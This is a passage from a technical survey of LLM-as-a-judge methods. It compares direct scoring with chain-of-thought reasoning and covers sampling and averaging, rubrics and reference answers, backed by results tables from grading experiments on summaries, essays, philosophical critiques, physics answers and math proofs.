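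The law doesn't determine whether reasoning increases or decreases the total variance. The totals in the table are equal only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If every piece of reasoning mentioned the sign error, every run would give 2 and the variance would be zero. Reasoning could also add variance by raising doubts that a direct score would never reflect. Finding out which happens with a given judge and prompt requires an experiment.

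Setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) hides the variation without resolving it, because the model takes the most probable token at each step and so produces only one line of reasoning and one score. That score may not be the most common one across sampled runs. Suppose the reasoning opens with "Correct" with probability 0.4 and then leads to a 4, or opens with "The" or "There" with probability 0.3 each and then leads to a 2. Greedy decoding gives 4 every time, although 60% of sampled runs would give 2.

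### Why the reasoning has to come first

A model writes from left to right, so a score that it writes first can't depend on an explanation that follows. The explanation can only justify a number that is already there. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared the two orders, using the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5. The judge rated news summaries from the SummEval collection and chatbot replies from Topical-Chat, each on four qualities such as coherence. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 ratings for each text and averaged them. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings, averaged here over the four qualities:

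| Instruction to the judge | News summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Give the score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Give a score, with no limit on the form of the reply | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Give the score, then explain it | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analyse the text, then give the score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Asking for analysis before the score worked best on average, but asking for the score first and an explanation afterwards also beat asking for a score alone. The explanation can't have caused that improvement, because it came after the score, so the cause must be the wording of the prompt. Chiang and Lee suggest that a judge that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones.

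The row with no limit on the reply supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number, much as it did when told to give only the score, but its correlations rose. About half of the total gain on the summaries and 60% of the gain on the chatbot replies therefore came with hardly any written reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that "score only" was a poor instruction for ChatGPT in 2023. It is weaker evidence that reasoning helps, and Chiang and Lee didn't find a significant difference between putting the reasoning before the score and putting it after. The case for putting it first rests more on how models produce text than on these figures.

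Chiang and Lee also tested the evaluation steps that G-Eval has a model write in advance. With ChatGPT as the judge, the steps raised the correlation for three qualities of the summaries and lowered it for fluency. For the chatbot replies, the steps lowered the correlation on one quality and made little difference on the others. The steps often just paraphrased the criteria already in the prompt, so they gave the judge little new information.

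Asking a model to explain its score doesn't help on every task. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), ChatGPT and three smaller open models rated short stories, and asking them to explain their ratings barely changed the overall correlations with human ratings.

### What reasoning adds to a rubric

One explanation for such mixed results is that reasoning helps when the prompt leaves the judge something to work out. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this fairly directly by removing parts of the grading prompt. Their full prompt contained the task, the reply to score, a reference answer worth 5, and a rubric describing every score from 1 to 5. The judge had to write detailed feedback and then give a number, while in the direct version it gave only the number.

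Yamauchi and colleagues sampled five scores from GPT-4o for each reply in BiGGen Bench, the collection that Li, Dou and colleagues used to test rubric order. They correlated the average of the five scores with the human scores, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the five agreed with each other (1 means that they were identical).

| Grading prompt contains | Correlation, direct | Correlation, CoT | Alpha, direct | Alpha, CoT |
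|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Rubric only | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | 0.833 | 0.896 |

When the prompt had a rubric, reasoning made practically no difference. Without a rubric, reasoning raised the correlation by 0.021 if the prompt had a reference answer and by 0.065 if it had neither. The most likely reason is that a judge without a rubric has to decide for itself what makes a reply good, and writing out the criteria helps it do so. Supplying the criteria in a rubric helped far more, raising the correlation for the bare direct prompt from 0.422 to 0.641, more than three times the gain from adding reasoning.

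The reference answer mattered less than the rubric, and it mattered most when there was no rubric. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.028 with the full CoT prompt and by 0.104 with a prompt that had no rubric. Llama-3.1-70B, which Yamauchi and colleagues tested only with CoT, depended more on both the reference answer and the rubric. Its correlation was 0.641 with the full prompt, 0.581 without the reference answer, 0.555 without the rubric and 0.346 without either. A rubric that described only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as one that described all five.

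The alpha columns are relevant to the variance argument. With a rubric, five direct scores agreed with each other about as well as five scores given after reasoning. Reasoning tends to narrow the token probabilities within a single run, so the similar agreement suggests that more of the total variation lay between pieces of reasoning, as in the physics example. Without a rubric, the scores agreed better after reasoning. Reasoning can therefore change where the uncertainty arises without increasing the total.

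The contrast was sharper on EvalBiasBench, a set of instructions that each come with a correct answer and a biased one. With the reference answer in the prompt, the alphas for direct and CoT scoring were within 0.02 of each other. Without it, the alpha for direct scoring fell to 0.647, while the alpha for CoT scoring stayed at 0.869. Perhaps a judge scoring a plausible wrong answer needs either to see the correct answer or to work it out before scoring. These figures measure only repeatability, and a judge can consistently give the same wrong score. GPT-4o itself also wrote the rubrics for this set.

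### Averaging several runs

Yamauchi and colleagues got a larger gain from a simpler change. With the full prompt, they compared a single greedy score with three ways of combining five sampled ones:

| Judge and prompt style | Greedy | Majority vote | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CoT | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CoT | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

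Taking the mean of the sampled scores worked best with every judge and every version of the prompt. For GPT-4o with the full prompt, it raised the correlation by about 0.03 over greedy decoding, while switching between direct and CoT scoring changed the correlation by at most 0.004. Yamauchi and colleagues think the mean beat the majority vote and the median because it allows intermediate values, such as 4.5 when a judge's scores are split between 4 and 5.

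Averaging also cancels chance, and that alone accounts for most of the gain. If a single sampled score correlates with human scores at $r_1$, and alpha is read as the reliability of a single score, then the average of $n$ scores should correlate at

$$r_n = r_1 \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\alpha}}$$

Given GPT-4o's correlation of 0.666 when five runs are averaged and its alpha of 0.908, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.641 for a single sampled score. Greedy decoding reached 0.635. For Llama, whose alpha was 0.806, the formula predicts 0.589, and greedy decoding reached 0.593. Greedy decoding therefore seems to be about as accurate as a single random run, and its perfect repeatability does not improve agreement with humans. The formula also limits GPT-4o's correlation with this prompt to about 0.67, no matter how many runs are averaged, so five runs already capture nearly all of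 the benefit.

This is a strong practical argument for direct scoring when a good rubric is available. Five direct scores performed as well here as five CoT scores, and they require only a handful of output tokens instead of five written assessments. If the provider reveals token probabilities, a single direct run may be enough.

A smaller test in education also found greedy decoding unhelpful, though it used a different measure. *ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had four judge models score simulated tutoring conversations and compared their average scores with those of 11 human experts. Requiring an explicit analysis before the score made the scores vary less. It also brought GPT-4.1's average much closer to the experts', by 0.992, apparently in points on the five-point scale. For the other judges, the shift was marginal. Greedy decoding widened the gap by 0.962 for Gemini 2.5 Pro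 and by 0.615 for GPT-4.1. Comparing averages mostly shows how severe the judges are, so GPT-4.1 might have become less harsh without getting any better at telling good tutoring from bad. The test also covered only one type of scenario.

### Steps that don't match the rubric

In the experiments so far, reasoning at worst wasted tokens when the model had a rubric, but an essay-grading experiment shows that it can also make scoring worse. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B score 1,500 stories by American pupils in grades 6 to 8. Each grade had its own reading passage and narrative task. Grade 6 pupils, for example, retold a babysitter's story from another character's point of view. Two trained raters had scored each story from 0 to 4, agreeing with a QWK of 0.94 to 0.96.

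All six grading prompts contained the full rubric. The plain zero-shot prompt asked only for a score. The plain CoT prompt told the judge to assess the narrative's clarity, development, organisation and language before giving a score. The plain few-shot prompt added five stories with their human scores. The other three were "guided" versions of these, based on Evidence-Centered Design, a method from educational testing in which the designer states what a score is meant to show about a student and what evidence would support it. The guided prompts explained how the rubric links features of a story to a score and warned the judge not to reward length for its own sake.

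Averaged here over the three grades, the QWKs with the human scores were:

| Prompt | Plain | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.633 | 0.704 |
| CoT | 0.524 | 0.649 |
| Few-shot | 0.700 | 0.848 |

Plain CoT did worst in every grade. It gave about 59% of the stories a 2, while humans gave 20% a 2. In grade 6, humans gave 100 of the sampled stories a 3. Plain zero-shot gave 30 of these a 3 and the other 70 a 2, while plain CoT gave 7 a 3 and 90 a 2.

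Some of this loss of agreement comes from the judge scoring more harshly, which a simple adjustment could correct. In grade 6, adding the steps lowered QWK from 0.626 to 0.500 but the Spearman correlation only from 0.744 to 0.715, so the judge still put the stories in nearly the same order. In grade 7, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.730 to 0.607, so the ordering got worse, which adjusting the scale would not fix.

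The CoT prompts added a particular list of steps, and the list lowered agreement with or without the guidance. The table does not isolate the effect of reasoning before the score. The guided zero-shot prompt requires the judge to write down the evidence and a rationale before the score, so it is CoT scoring too, despite its label. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, which normally thinks before it replies, so even the plain zero-shot scores probably had some reasoning behind them.

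The steps are a likely cause because they list general virtues of writing, while the rubric covers specific features such as dialogue, pacing and details from the source text, and sets a score of 0 for copied stories. A judge that works through general virtues can find something to praise and something to criticise in almost any story, which would push scores towards the middle. Xiong and colleagues give a similar explanation, that reasoning helps less when the judge has no clear standard.

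The best prompt, guided few-shot, gave the judge examples of good reasoning. It used the same five scored stories as the plain few-shot prompt, but added to each an analysis of the evidence and the reason for its score. Guidance alone raised the zero-shot QWK by 0.07 and the scored examples alone raised it by about 0.07, but together they raised it by 0.215. The added analyses probably explain the extra gain, although no prompt in the experiment tested their effect separately.

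### Extended thinking

Reasoning models can also produce extended thinking, which is long reasoning written before the visible reply. Users can usually turn it on or off. Companies train models to do this largely on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. It is much less obvious whether extended thinking helps an LLM judge assess a philosophical argument, which has no answer key.

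*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test it. The dataset, LMCA, contains short texts that take a position on a topic such as ethics, decision theory or AI safety, together with critiques of those positions. Its premise is that experts who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on whether a given objection to it is any good. In the 2025 version, six researchers rated 951 critiques from 0 to 1 on criteria including how central the attacked claim is to the position, how strongly the critique refutes that claim, and how good the critique is overall. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them.

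One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because a report of someone's belief is a factual statement, whatever the belief is about. They gave 0.95 or above to a better critique, which is that the moral claim is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4 wrote a long step-by-step assessment and mentioned that the premise describes a belief, but still gave the bad critique 0.9. The assessment reaches this high score confidently, like the runs in the physics example that pass over the sign error. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure,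 in which the model writes a lot but reaches its conclusion without much real thought.

To score a judge, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted ranking error. They take every pair of critiques of the same position in which the human rating $h_i$ is higher than $h_j$, and compare the judge's ratings $m_i$ and $m_j$:

$$L_{ij} = (h_i - h_j) \times \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i > m_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } m_i = m_j \\ 1 & \text{if } m_i < m_j \end{cases}$$

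The measure averages the penalty for misordering critiques over the pairs for each position, and then over positions. Reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02, while reversing an excellent and a worthless one adds nearly 1. A judge's overall severity doesn't affect the result, because the measure depends only on the order of the judge's ratings. Random ratings score 0.173, and the best judge in the 2025 test, GPT-5, scored 0.080.

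Ten pairs of judges differed in whether they used extended thinking. Lower errors are better:

| Judge model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.135 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.138 | 0.139 |
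| Qwen3-4B | 0.149 | 0.142 |
| Magistral Medium / Mistral Medium | 0.141 | 0.145 |
| Magistral Small / Mistral Small | 0.150 | 0.165 |

The thinking judge had a lower error than its non-thinking counterpart in six pairs and a higher error in three, and the average difference was about 0.001. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 0.02 either side of each figure, so none of the differences is clearly larger than the noise, although a proper test would compare the two judges in each pair critique by critique. In the Qwen and Mistral pairs, the thinking version is a separately trained model, so those four comparisons also reflect differences in training.

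Cooper and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the judges without extended thinking also reasoned, because the prompt ends by telling the judge to "think step by step" before giving its rating. The table therefore shows how much additional thinking helps a judge that already writes out its reasoning, and provides no evidence about direct scoring.

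In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on documents that average more than 9,000 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and stories. They measured accuracy as the share of judgments that match those of human experts. Extended thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy by four to six percentage points under all four grading prompts, but the surveys account for most of that drop. Surveys count twice in the average, once for structure and once for content. The columns on the right exclude them.

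| Grading prompt | All tasks, no thinking | All tasks, thinking | Without surveys, no thinking | Without surveys, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.6% | 49.8% | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| With rubric | 55.9% | 51.1% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| With reference | 59.1% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| With both | 60.8% | 54.5% | 59.7% | 58.9% |

On the remaining tasks, thinking changed average accuracy by less than a point. The surveys are the longest documents, at nearly 29,000 tokens on average, and the judge had to rank several of them together, so the length of the prompt may have impaired the thinking. The small differences on the right are averages of larger gains and losses that offset each other, so they are a poor guide to whether thinking will help with a particular task. With a rubric, thinking raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 39% to 50%. With both a rubric and a reference,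 it lowered accuracy at checking whether a final answer was correct from 78% to 68%.

### Direct ratings of the same arguments

A follow-up to the LMCA work, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, does compare direct scoring with CoT. Its authors wanted a judge they could train on the expert ratings. Training a model to reason well would normally require examples of good reasoning, and the dataset consists mostly of bare numbers. They therefore asked for a single digit from 0 to 9 with nothing before it and computed the expected score from the token probabilities. Before any training, they checked how much accuracy this gave up:

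| Judge model | Direct rating | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning reduced the weighted ranking error by 8% for Qwen and by 23% for Opus 4.8. The direct and CoT ratings used different numbers of samples. Qwen's direct rating is computed from token probabilities in one pass, so it contains no sampling noise. Opus 4.8 doesn't reveal its token probabilities, so the authors switched off extended thinking, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight replies. Each CoT figure averages only three runs. Fewer samples leave more noise in the ratings, which should put CoT at a disadvantage, so the difference in sampling can't easily explain its lower error.

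Still, the evaluation covers only two models, is small by the authors' own description, and has no margins of error. The gap for Opus 4.8 is 0.015, no larger than the gap between Magistral Small and Mistral Small in the thinking comparison. If the benefit is real, it fits the idea that reasoning helps when the judge has something to work out. The prompt defines scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but no general rubric can settle whether a particular objection to a particular argument succeeds. It also makes sense that the stronger judge would gain more, since its reasoning is more likely to be correct.

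Comparisons between scoring with and without reasoning also depend on the judge skipping the reasoning when told to. Models don't always do so, a problem that *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines, so it is worth checking that a supposedly direct reply contains only a number.

Newer results on LMCA don't help to separate the prompt styles. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) ran every model at its maximum effort. The dataset has also grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, now reports the Pearson correlation with the experts' average rating, multiplied by 100, with an estimated ceiling of about 85. These scores can't be compared with the ranking errors from 2025.

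Training improved Qwen's ratings much more than reasoning did. In one held-out part of the data, Qwen before training gave a rating of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated at 0.1 or below. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave none of them such a high rating. Its direct ratings improved on all five held-out parts. On the one part where training ran for longer, the ranking error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0532. That improvement was nearly seven times what Qwen had gained from reasoning.

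## Scoring with a reference answer in the prompt

Written reasoning can draw only on what the judge model has already learned. If the model has learned that ice floats because of trapped air, it will give a wrong mark, and longer reasoning may only make the justification more persuasive. A reference answer supplies the missing fact and shows what a particular score requires. If the prompt lists "water expands on freezing, so ice is less dense" as worth 4, the full mark, the judge can tell that one short sentence is enough and that a paragraph on hydrogen bonds isn't required.

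Like a reference answer, a rubric can set the scoring scale. This is probably why removing the reference answer did less damage in Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment when the prompt still had a rubric. Facts from the reference answer are harder to replace, unless the rubric also contains them.

### Three ways to use a reference answer

The simplest way to use a reference answer is as an answer key. The grading prompt of *AMO-Bench* (2025), a set of competition mathematics problems, contains the problem, the reference answer and the student's answer. The judge decides whether the two answers are equivalent, as 0.5 and 1/2 are, and outputs "Correct" or "Incorrect". It doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

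A reference answer can also be an example with a known score, such as an essay that human markers gave 13 out of 20. It shows the judge what standard of work earns what mark, so it doesn't have to be correct, or even good, and it may have little in common with the new essay. However, the judge may copy the example's mark, as happened with the low-scoring examples that Li, Dou and colleagues tested.

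The most demanding use is an explicit instruction to list differences before scoring. The earlier prompt about ice said "Compare the two and reply with the number only", so nobody could see the comparison. This version makes the judge write it out:

> Mark this answer from 0 to 4. The question was "Why does ice float on water?" and the student wrote "because it is lighter than water". An answer worth 4 is "water expands on freezing, so ice is less dense". First list every difference between the two answers. For each one, say whether it is an error, an omission or only a difference in wording. Then give the mark.

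The list for this student has two entries: the student wrote "lighter" where the reference answer has "less dense", and left out the expansion. The omission is certain, so the mark depends mostly on whether "lighter" is an error or loose wording. A teacher who disagrees with the mark can see which decision produced it.

This is CoT scoring in which the reasoning has a set task. That leaves the judge less room to drift into general virtues, as the judge in Xiong and colleagues' essay experiment seems to have done. But the list records only departures from the reference answer, which could make the judge harsher, particularly towards a good answer that takes another approach. (One can also ask only whether the student's answer beats the reference answer, but that is a pairwise comparison.)

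### Grading failures on MT-Bench

The practice goes back to the 2023 MT-Bench paper. Zheng and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 made mistakes when grading elementary math problems that it could solve when asked separately. They showed GPT-4 two weak chatbots' answers to ten math questions, presenting each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

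These counts describe a 2023 model on ten easy questions, and the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The source of the reference answers is of more lasting interest. GPT-4, which was also the judge, answered each question without seeing the chatbots' answers, and Zheng and colleagues then pasted its solution into the grading prompt. The reference therefore contained nothing that the judge couldn't have worked out. It helped because GPT-4 often repeated the chatbots' mistakes when it solved a problem with their answers in view.

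A judge can use this method without human help only on questions it answers correctly. *No Free Labels* checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the reference answer dropped a minus sign, got 0 and said that the three points lie on a line.

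### Questions the judge can't answer

To measure the effect of such errors, *No Free Labels* corrected the faulty references and added 160 new questions on business and finance. Experts wrote these questions and their reference answers by hand, taking about an hour per question. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators labelled each response correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. They reasoned before each verdict, and the majority verdict from five runs was used. Because each judge had also answered the questions, they could be split by whether the judge had answered them correctly.

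These are the kappas with the human labels when the judge graded one response at a time:

| Judge model | All questions: no reference | All: judge's own | All: human | Judge had been wrong: no reference | Wrong: judge's own | Wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
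| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

A human reference answer helped every judge, especially on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. On those questions, it raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.21 to 0.67, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. A strong judge answers most questions correctly, so an overall figure can hide how poorly it scores responses to the questions it gets wrong. This weakness matters most when the test is hard or when the models under test are better than the judge.

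A reference answer written by the judge itself can improve its judgments when the answer is correct and worsen them when it is wrong. When judges picked the more correct of two responses, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 with its own answer as the reference on questions it had answered correctly, and fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it had answered incorrectly. The margins of error on that drop are wide, but all five judges showed a drop.

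The paper also reports that a small judge with good references can beat a large one with self-written references. When grading single responses, Qwen with human references reached 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own reached 0.52. On pairs of responses, GPT-4o did better, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

The benefit of the human references is probably somewhat overstated. The annotators were told to grade as if these same references were correct, so a judge given them was using the annotators' own answer key. Where a reference was wrong, the judge and the annotators would have made the same error. Experts had checked each business and finance answer at least twice, which limits the problem, but a teacher who marks from a different key should expect a smaller gain.

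It matters little who wrote the reference answer, provided it is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked about as well as the human ones:

| Reference answer in the prompt | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by humans | 0.61 |
| Taken from another question at random | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

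The gap between 0.69 and 0.61 is within the margins of error. Someone with a limited budget can therefore have a model write the reference answers and pay people only to check them. However, a judge given its own answer as the reference favours its own responses more than it does without a reference.

The wrong references mostly made judges reject correct responses. An irrelevant reference did not have this effect, so the judges were evidently relying on the content of the references. The prompt told them that the reference answer is always correct, but GPT-4o sometimes overruled it. When a reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an IRA, an American retirement account, GPT-4o was the only judge to point out the mistake and accept the correct response.

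Even with a good reference answer in the prompt, a language model is evidently still useful, because checking a response against the reference takes more than matching words. In the test with pairs of responses, the researchers tried simple programs that pick the response most similar to the reference. The best of these reached a kappa of 0.38, while the judge models with human references ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

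### Correct and false solutions in physics

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges with direct scoring. GPT-3.5 had answered 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks, mostly worth one or two marks, and three people had marked the answers. Five judge models marked the same answers first without a solution, then with the official solution in the prompt, then with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the official ones, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

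The errors are mean absolute errors as a share of the available marks:

| Judge model | Blind | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

A correct solution reduced the average error by about a third, and a false one multiplied it by two and a half. This allows a rough estimate of how many bad references a marker can tolerate. If a share $q$ of the reference answers is false, using them beats blind marking as long as

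$$q < \frac{e_{\text{blind}} - e_{\text{correct}}}{e_{\text{false}} - e_{\text{correct}}}$$

where each $e$ is the error under that condition. With the five judges' average errors, the limit is about 18%. It ranges from 4% for Grok, which gained little from correct solutions, to 30% for Claude. The share of faulty references in the MT-Bench questions was 37.5%. The limit also depends on the answers. A false solution mainly hurts correct ones, and humans had given full marks to 57% of the answers here, so the harm would be smaller on a test that nearly everyone fails.

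Yeadon and colleagues conclude that judges defer to the reference instead of checking the physics. That is fair, but the prompt told the judges to compare answers with the solution and to be strict, so they were partly following instructions. The deference was also far from complete. The Spearman correlation between the five judges' average marks and the human marks fell only from 0.885 with the correct solution to 0.772 with the false one. Many of the errors under false solutions were close to the maximum, which suggests that the judges rejected some correct answers outright and marked others more or less normally.

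In the same experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.4 or 0.8 changed DeepSeek-V3.2's error by at most 0.012 in all three conditions, while adding the correct solution changed it by 0.073. But individual marks can vary while the average over 1,151 questions stays nearly the same. Even at temperature 0, about one blind mark in ten varied across five runs.

Reasoning made a much bigger difference than temperature:

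| Judge | Blind | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, CoT | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.253 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, extended thinking | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.391 |

Step-by-step reasoning without a solution worked about as well as a solution without reasoning, and using both worked best. One would expect this if the judge could do most of the calculations but skipped them when it had to give a mark at once. This also explains why reasoning added almost nothing to a full prompt in Yamauchi and colleagues' results, since few chatbot replies contain a number to recalculate.

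DeepSeek-Reasoner's results are harder to explain, because it was the most accurate of the three when marking blind but the least accurate with either kind of solution. Yeadon and colleagues write that a correct solution still improved its accuracy, but their figures show its error rising from 0.103 to 0.125. They suggest that extended thinking may dwell on the comparison and so strengthen the deference, but this is only a guess because it is based on one model.

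### Comparing before scoring in mathematics

The strongest support for an explicit comparison comes from *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR. It tested five judge models on two sets of human-graded solutions to competition mathematics problems, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Measured by correlation with the human grades, prompts that told the judge to compare the student's solution with a reference answer were among the three best strategies for every model and the best for three of the five.

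Free-form CoT often made the grading less consistent and had no significant effect on agreement. Structured reasoning did better, often beating scores given without any CoT, especially with models built for reasoning such as DeepSeek-R1. This fits the idea that the judge benefits from a set task. In the physics result, by contrast, a plain instruction to reason step by step was enough. The obvious way to check a short physics answer is to redo the calculation, but a page-long proof has many places to look and no number to check.

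Three more elaborate procedures, G-Eval, Debate and Chain-of-Verification, did worse than the simple prompts. In Debate, several copies of a model argue about the grade. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions to check its own draft and then answers them. Rankings don't measure the size of an advantage, and they can't show that the instruction to compare caused it unless the rival prompts contained the same reference answer.

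The advantage is also only an average one. *Mixture of Graders*, a 2026 paper that used the same two sets, compared 13 strategies and again found comparison the best single choice, but another strategy turned out to be best in 76% of cases. That figure is weak evidence that the right strategy depends on the problem, because if all 13 were equally good, luck alone would put another one ahead about 92% of the time. Better evidence comes from a small model that the researchers trained to choose a strategy before grading, which reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy.

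*RefGrader*, however, found extra steps useful. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading in a single step, reliably flagged incorrect proofs but struggled with partial credit. To address this, it uses a multi-step procedure that first turns reference solutions into a rubric for the particular problem. The rubric gives the judge new information, which a debate does not.

### Reference answers and rubrics for proofs

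Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, compared reference solutions with problem-specific rubrics directly. Experts scored 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. Six judge models scored the same proofs with four versions of the prompt, giving these mean absolute errors in points:

| Judge model | Neither | Reference only | Rubric only | Both |
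|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The rubric helped much more than the reference solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the rubrics from the reference solutions, so they contained the key steps and the points for each. The experts had also used these rubrics. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated rubric instead, its accuracy fell, so part of the gain came from using the same marking scheme as the experts.

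Adding the reference solution to the rubric reduced the error for o3 and increased it for the other five judges. This seems to be because it made every judge more lenient, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. The extra leniency helped o3, which had been too harsh, but worsened the scores of judges that were already too generous. Gemini and GPT-4o ranked the proofs better with the reference solution, even though their scores had larger errors.

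One possible reason for the leniency is that the judge fills gaps in a proof with steps from the reference. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers had Qwen 2.5-72B grade short science answers with a reference answer and a rubric, and replaced some students' answers with text that had no content, such as the single word "solution". The judge rejected over 90% of these and similar tricks, but in some of the remaining cases it reconstructed a justification from the reference answer and credited the student with it.

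Errors on proofs scored without reference material ran in the same direction as in *No Free Labels*. On problems that o3 couldn't solve itself, it scored proofs 1.4 points higher without the reference and rubric than with them. It gave one flawed proof 7 without them, calling it "essentially correct", but found the logical error and gave it 1 when it had them.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 48 solutions to six problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme raised QWK by only 0.06 on average, even though people had made the flawed proofs by inserting errors into the reference solutions, which ought to make comparison easy. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues report that these smaller models often failed to follow the reference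 solution and made things up. No model reached a QWK of 0.70 with or without the extra material, while two experts reached 0.76 with each other.

### Valid answers by another route

Suppose a student explains that ice floats because it can displace its own weight of water before it is fully submerged. The explanation is correct but mentions neither expansion nor density, so a list of its differences from the reference answer would make it look wrong.

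In the physics experiment, Yeadon and colleagues looked for answers on which all five judges agreed and contradicted the humans. Adding the official solutions reduced the number of worthless answers that got full marks from 13 to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that got zero rose from 9 to 12. That rise is too small to mean much, but the number notably didn't fall. In one case the judges rejected 9.361 yards where the official solution had 9.4, and in another they rejected a reasonable estimate of the number of books in a library. They did this even though the prompt explicitly allowed credit for correct alternative methods.

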